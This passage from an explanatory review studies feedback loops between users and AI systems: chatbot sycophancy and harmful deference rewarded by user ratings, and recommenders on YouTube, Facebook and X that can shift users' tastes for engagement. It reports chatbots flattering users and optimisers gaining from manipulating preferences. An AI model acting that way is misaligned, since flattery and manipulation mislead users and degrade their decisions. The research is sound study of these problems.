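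They also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. A much smaller number showed signs that the harm had actually happened, and their ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who had sent a message that Claude wrote for them, for example to a former partner, often regretted it, and these conversations received fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. Users who had come to believe something false mostly went on believing it, and their conversations received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

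So people give poor ratings when they notice a harm, but not when the harm is that they fail to notice something. These comparisons do not prove that users preferred the risky answers, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated safer ones. People who rate their conversations are also not typical users. The share of rated conversations that were risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more open about their problems, or different people were giving ratings.

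They also tested one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, they generated 32 answers and used the reward model to pick one. Its picks were harmful about as often as answers chosen at random. The reward model did not show the apparent bias found in users' ratings, but it would not have corrected a model that had learned that bias from another signal.

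### Flattery in late 2026

In many everyday decisions, approval and real help seem to go together. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. The participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The models were sycophantic, in that 62 per cent of the considerations they raised supported the user's leaning. Yet the discussions narrowed by about a fifth the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions, and made answers more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82 per cent expected the gap to widen.

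When Conlon and Schwardmann told the models to be more sycophantic, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77 per cent and the narrowing disappeared. Users found these conversations slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They also preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o without knowing which they were using. These results contrast with the protests over GPT-4o, but the protesters were devoted users, many with established habits, and the experiment was not about emotional support.

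The researchers also sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude and Gemini that were in use in September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. By this measure, chatbots in general have become neither less sycophantic after the promises that followed the GPT-4o update nor more sycophantic as companies competed for users. The test covers only a model's first reply, so it would not detect a model that gives in when a user insists.

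In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. It was accurate 59.6 per cent of the time with no special instructions, 81.9 per cent when told to put accuracy before agreement, and 8.7 per cent when told to agree. About 200 people then discussed political topics with one of four versions, and another 198 used one to improve their emails. Participants found the version told to prioritise accuracy less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions, but with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

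The experiments on approval seem to disagree, but they compared flattery with different alternatives:

| Experiment | Alternative to the flattering model | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A disapproving model | The flattering model |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral and a challenging model | The flattering model |
| Naveed and Fain | An ordinary model | No clear difference |
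| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary model | The ordinary model, by a small margin |

A simple explanation is that approval rises with flattery up to roughly the level of an ordinary chatbot, then levels off or falls. If so, a company that trained on approval alone would have little reason to change that level, even though a franker model would be more accurate under pressure. Flattery at that level is closer to a collusive equilibrium than the April update was, because it has lasted more than two years. But companies also train on other signals, and nobody has shown that users' ratings keep flattery where it is. People in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also made better decisions with an ordinary model than with none, so the outcome is mediocre only compared with what a franker model might achieve.

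Users may also be adapting. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who know chatbots flatter them discount the flattery, much as an employer might discount rising A-level grades. In their experiment, the gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly, as this explanation predicts. However, frequent users may differ in other ways.

A user who makes allowances for flattery will not be overconfident, but will learn little from the praise. Suppose half of all business plans are good, and a frank model praises 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. A plan that it praises has a 90 per cent chance of being good. If a flattering model praises every good plan and 80 per cent of the bad ones, a plan that it praises has a 56 per cent chance of being good, which is little better than the 50 per cent chance for any plan.

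## Recommender systems: YouTube, Facebook and X

A chatbot writes its own answers, while a recommender system chooses among things that people have already made, such as videos on YouTube or posts on Facebook. The people who make them can adapt too, so the loop has three sides:

1. The system predicts how each user will respond to the available items and puts the most promising ones at the top.
2. Users click, watch, comment or scroll past. Companies call these responses engagement.
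3. The company retrains the system on the responses, and the system ranks again.
4. Meanwhile, users' tastes may change because of what they see, and content makers produce more of whatever the ranking rewards.

Engagement is an item's relative fitness here, while what users say they value could serve as an external standard.

### Narrowing without a change in taste

The loop can narrow what people see even if their tastes never change. Suppose a user would click on 60 per cent of football videos and 50 per cent of cooking videos. A simple recommender tries each topic once and from then on shows whichever has the higher click rate so far. There is a 20 per cent chance that the user clicks on the cooking video and ignores the football one. If that happens, football's click rate is zero and cooking's will always be above zero, so the recommender never shows football again. It is locked in to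 the topic the user likes less because it has stopped collecting data on football, and showing football occasionally would fix this.

In a 2018 simulation by Allison Chaney and colleagues, retraining a recommender on users' responses to its earlier recommendations made their consumption more alike without making them better off. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues cite this and similar work in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) as evidence that even recommenders that look only one step ahead can influence users in undesirable ways. They also note that researchers wrote the rules for these simulated users by hand, so the results depend on whether real people follow similar rules.

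### The gain from predictable users

A recommender that maximises clicks over a long period may also have an incentive to change people's tastes. Suppose another user is in the mood for cooking on 60 per cent of days and football on the rest, and clicks only when the day's video suits their mood. The recommender cannot detect moods, so its best choice for tomorrow is cooking. Showing cooking every day gets 60 clicks in 100 days.

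Suppose that 30 days of nothing but football would turn this user into a fan who wants football on 90 per cent of days. During that time, the recommender gets 12 clicks instead of 18. Afterwards, it gets 0.9 clicks a day instead of 0.6. It has made up the loss by day 50, and by day 100 it has 75 clicks instead of 60. It gains because a fan is easier to predict. A learning algorithm could discover this without any notion of taste, by trying different sequences of videos and keeping those that lead to more clicks.

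It is harder to say whether the user gains. A football fan sees a suitable video more often than before, but by the user's original tastes, a football video is suitable on only 40 days in 100, compared with 60 for a cooking video.

### Estimating the shift before release

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate such shifts before they release a recommender. Their method has three steps:

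1. Train a model on records of what users saw and what they chose. The model infers users' tastes from their choices and predicts how those tastes will change.
2. Use the model to simulate the same users with the new recommender.
3. Score the items that the simulated users choose by three sets of tastes: those they have at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

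Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as a proxy for having no recommender. They assume that a large departure from the resulting tastes should be examined more closely, but not that those tastes are good.

They tested the method on simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle, and who were easier to predict in some directions than in others. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove most users towards one spot. Training for immediate engagement had the same effect, but more weakly. Higher scores in the table mean that the chosen items suited those tastes better:

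| What the recommender maximised | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three scores, long-term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement scored best on engagement and worst on the other two measures. Training on all three scores avoided the most extreme shifts but reduced engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it would matter to a company that sells advertising.

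These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers had to learn this from 10,000 short records of choices, the method still ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated the damage. Judged by the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored −1.83, but the method estimated 1.48. A company might therefore be able to use the method to tell which of two systems is worse, but not whether the better one is acceptable. The researchers also chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, so the experiment doesn't show how often real recommenders shift tastes.

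### Earlier, later or momentary preferences

Adding up three scores avoids having to decide which tastes should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine that decision directly. They start from the usual mathematical description of a system that takes actions $a_t$ in situations $s_t$ and collects rewards over $H$ steps, and let the reward depend on the person's state of mind $\theta$, which the actions can change:

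$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The difficulty is which $\theta$ to use. It could be the person's state at the start, at each moment or at the end.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first, Bob hates this and scores it at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. If showing him nothing scores 0, the three standards judge three such steps as follows:

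| Preferences that count | Score | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original ones | −300 | Never show conspiracy theories |
| Those he has at each moment | +100 | Show them, because the later gains outweigh the first loss |
| His final ones | +300 | Show them, even if it has only one step |

Most people would side with the original Bob, but the same numbers could describe a child who hates the first piano lesson and later loves playing. The formula gives the same result in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a moral judgement.

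Original preferences can also be a bad guide. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, a system guided by his original preferences would keep him one, and would win him back if he lost interest. Retraining may not help, because Bob will say that he is happy as he is. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system guided by that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even after he had come to hate it.

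Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained for long-term engagement use momentary preferences, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They say standard RLHF is similar to using final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

A shorter planning horizon does not solve the problem. Optimizing only one or two steps ahead removes the incentive to convert Bob if momentary preferences count, but it rewards clickbait, which attracts clicks now and erodes trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

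The most cautious rule that Carroll and colleagues consider lets a system influence someone only if every version of that person would find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. For Bob, only a policy of doing nothing meets this condition. They conclude that each of the eight rules they compared either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

### Proposals from 2026

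Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the cautious rule would often recommend doing nothing, because doing nothing always passes it. They also consider influence on preferences unavoidable and not bad in itself. They propose that a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how it may change that person. One limit is on conflict between layers of preference, for example between wanting to work longer hours and caring about the family those hours are meant to support. Another is on how much the person, looking back at the end, would wish things had gone differently.

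Bob would pass the second test, since by the end he is glad to have seen the conspiracy theories. Kanwal and Tran also want beliefs to stay grounded in evidence and influence to stay free of manipulation, so his protection would have to come from those requirements. The first test has a similar weakness, because the disagreement it measures between layers disappears whether someone cuts their hours or stops caring about their family. Someone must also decide how much conflict and regret to allow, and choosing those thresholds still requires a moral judgement.

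Holding people to their earlier preferences also has a drawback. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, a personal assistant pulls its user towards its picture of the user's values, which is always slightly out of date. If living conditions change steadily, the equations imply that the user's values lag behind those conditions $1 + \alpha/\lambda$ times as far as they would without an assistant, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the pull and $\lambda$ is the speed at which the assistant updates its picture. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the lag is three times as large. Tomašev and colleagues therefore favour assistants that adapt how strongly they hold to a user's recorded values.

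### What field studies measure

Studies of real platforms measure at least four things: what people see, what they do, how satisfied they say they are, and whether their preferences or opinions undergo lasting change. A system can change any of these without changing the others.

Studies that only observe users also have trouble separating the system's influence from the users' own choices. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. Counting clicks attributes the visit to the recommender, but this person might have searched for a hat anyway. Such counts attribute 10 to 30 per cent of a site's activity to recommendations, which probably overstates their effect. Similarly, someone who watches increasingly extreme videos may be following the recommendations,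 or may be looking for extreme videos and finding them there.

### Facebook rewards comments, and publishers respond

The best-documented case of content makers adapting began in January 2018, when Facebook changed its ranking to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". According to *Facebook Friends?*, a study of nonprofit publishers, Facebook warned that pages whose posts people did not react to or comment on could lose the most reach. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, describes the point system Facebook used to measure success. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30.

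People comment when they are angry as well as when they are moved. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking favoured divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to produce bad content. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, but Facebook's own researchers heard similar complaints from political parties in several countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent.

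Data from the tracking company NewsWhip partly fit this account. Nieman Lab's *Two months post News Feed tweak real news is not drowning* (2018) reports that comments rose from 3.36 per cent of engagement with top posts in January 2016 to 11 per cent after the change, though some of the rise may have come before the change. Its *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change has spurred an angry* (2019) reports that articles on divisive topics had gained. But The Drum's *NewsWhip study downplays fears Facebook algorithm change will kill publishers* (2018) reports that interactions with the 25 largest publishers had increased over the year and that clickbait had declined. This increase does not contradict BuzzFeed's figures, because interactions on Facebook can rise while visits to a publisher's own website fall.

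Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, tracked the change for longer. They collected lists of the pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed, sampled a tenth of these, and analysed 193 million posts from 2012 to 2023. Over the whole period, about 18 per cent of posts were political. In the first year after the change, the political share was 15.5 per cent higher in relative terms than earlier trends predicted, and by the fourth year it was 22.1 per cent higher. The number of political posts hardly changed, so the total number of posts must have been about 13 per cent lower than expected in the first year.

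Zaman and colleagues conclude that Facebook had filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds, but their data cover what pages published, not what Facebook displayed. A simpler explanation is that makers of non-political content adapted by posting less once fewer people saw it. The comparison with earlier trends also cannot rule out other causes, such as the 2018 and 2020 elections.

Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties by the first half of 2019. The researchers thought the ranking change was a possible cause but, here too, found it difficult to be sure. Fraxanet, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* that a ranking that rewards comments could raise both engagement and ideological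 segregation. If people with strong views comment more, such a ranking would show both sides more extreme material. This is also a conjecture about what caused the patterns they found.

### YouTube: bots that copy real viewers

Critics have often accused YouTube of leading viewers towards extreme videos. To test this, a researcher needs to know what the same viewer would have watched without following the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, approximated this with four automated accounts, or bots. All four first watched the same 60 videos as a real person, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The others followed fixed rules, such as always playing the video at the top of the sidebar.

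The researchers repeated this for 125 viewing histories, most of them from people who watched far-right channels. On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person had chosen. The difference was small for people who watched mainly centrist videos and grew with the number of far-right videos in the person's history, so the recommendations had a moderating influence mostly on the heaviest viewers of far-right videos.

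In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right videos largely disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, regardless of the length of the history. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90. At least in the sidebar, recommendations adapted to the change in viewing, which is evidence against lock-in by the algorithm alone.

The study has important limits. It covers only the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its system to recommend less borderline content, and the bots packed months of viewing into two or three days. The bots also chose videos by position or at random, rather than by interest as people do. A sidebar with one extreme video in 30 looks moderate on average, but it gives someone who wants extreme videos a new one each time. The design also takes each person's tastes as given. If recommendations in earlier years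 had helped to form those tastes, the study would still treat them as the person's own preferences.

### X: what people engage with and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with stated satisfaction on X, which was still called Twitter at the time. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the platform's ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Users then rated the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary:

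| Measure | Ranked tweets compared with recent ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but liked the ranked political tweets less. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so for politics, what held users' attention differed from what they said they wanted.

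This is the closest that the evidence from recommenders comes to a collusive equilibrium. The platform gets engagement and users keep coming back, even though they say the political part of the feed is worse than a plain list of recent posts. Facebook's change also fits this description. In the summer of 2018, many users told the company that their feeds had got worse, while tests showed that the change mostly increased the number of daily users. When staff later proposed to weaken a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of shares, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, did not want to do so if it would materially reduce interactions. Content makers also had little reason to leave the arrangement on their own. According to Facebook's researchers, Spanish parties said they tried not to attack opponents harshly, but "you use what works".

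The evidence shows a single change of direction rather than cycling. Facebook raised the weight of comments in 2018 and, partly in response to public criticism, began tests in 2021 to lower it for political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) found that news became less visible in the following years. The companies did not lose their signal, because comments and clicks still distinguished one post from another, but these measures rewarded some posts that users said they did not want.

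Ranking by stated preferences also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's ratings, the selection became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it lost tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Users might therefore be more satisfied with a feed from which they learned less about their opponents. However, there were only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with millions might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

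### Experiments that changed the feed

Ratings of single tweets cannot show whether a feed has lasting effects on people. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. This counts against the idea that the ranking was keeping people's opinions from changing, although the effects of the changes in what they saw may have offset one another.

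A more targeted experiment did find an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to move posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in 1,256 people's X feeds. Within ten days, this changed how people felt about the opposing party. The experiment shows that such posts can affect readers, but not how much X's own ranking affects them.

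Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (a different Gauthier from the study of alignment collapse), tested the platform's own ranking in both directions. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before. The middle columns show what happened to this group, and the last column shows the effect of switching the ranking off for people who had been using it:

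| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | −1.0 points |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | −0.8 points |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +0.2 points |

People's opinions shifted in a conservative direction when the ranking was switched on, but switching it off had no statistically significant effects. Neither change affected which party people supported, how they felt about the other party or how satisfied they were with their lives.

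The researchers attribute part of this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and they kept following these activists after switching back to the chronological feed. Temporary exposure can therefore have a lasting effect on what people see. If this explanation is right, the null result from Facebook does not show that ranking has no influence, because the participants had already used a ranked feed for years.

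But the two groups also differed before the experiment. The ranking may more easily influence people who had chosen the chronological feed than those who had kept the default. The study measured opinions on current events, not what people want from a feed. It also did not test months later whether the new opinions had lasted.

### Why slow loops are hard to detect

An effect that builds slowly can be too small to detect in an experiment of a few weeks. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, the margin of error on the combined measure of political opinion was about 0.09 standard deviations for people who switched the ranking on. An influence that grew by 0.01 standard deviations a week would reach 0.07 after seven weeks, too small to distinguish reliably from zero in that experiment. If it kept growing at that rate, it would exceed 0.5 after a year, but it might equally fade as people got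 used to the feed.

Running the same experiment for longer would still not measure how content makers respond to the ranking. If every party on a platform makes 80 per cent of its posts negative because the ranking rewards this, people with a chronological feed see those posts too. There may then be no measured difference between the two groups, even though both would see fewer negative posts if the ranking had never existed. Milli and colleagues raise this problem about their own audit, and add that a ranked feed influences whom people follow, so it gradually shapes the chronological feed used for comparison.

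Facebook's change in 2018 has the opposite weakness. It applied to everyone, so its effects include the makers' response, but there was no similar group without the change for comparison. An experiment could combine the strengths of both by changing the ranking for randomly chosen communities, including the people who post in them, for a year or more. To test for a lasting shift in preference, researchers could then give everyone the same feed and see whether the two groups' choices still differed months later. They would need communities that rarely see one another's posts, such as speakers of different languages, and a platform willing to risk lower engagement for a year.
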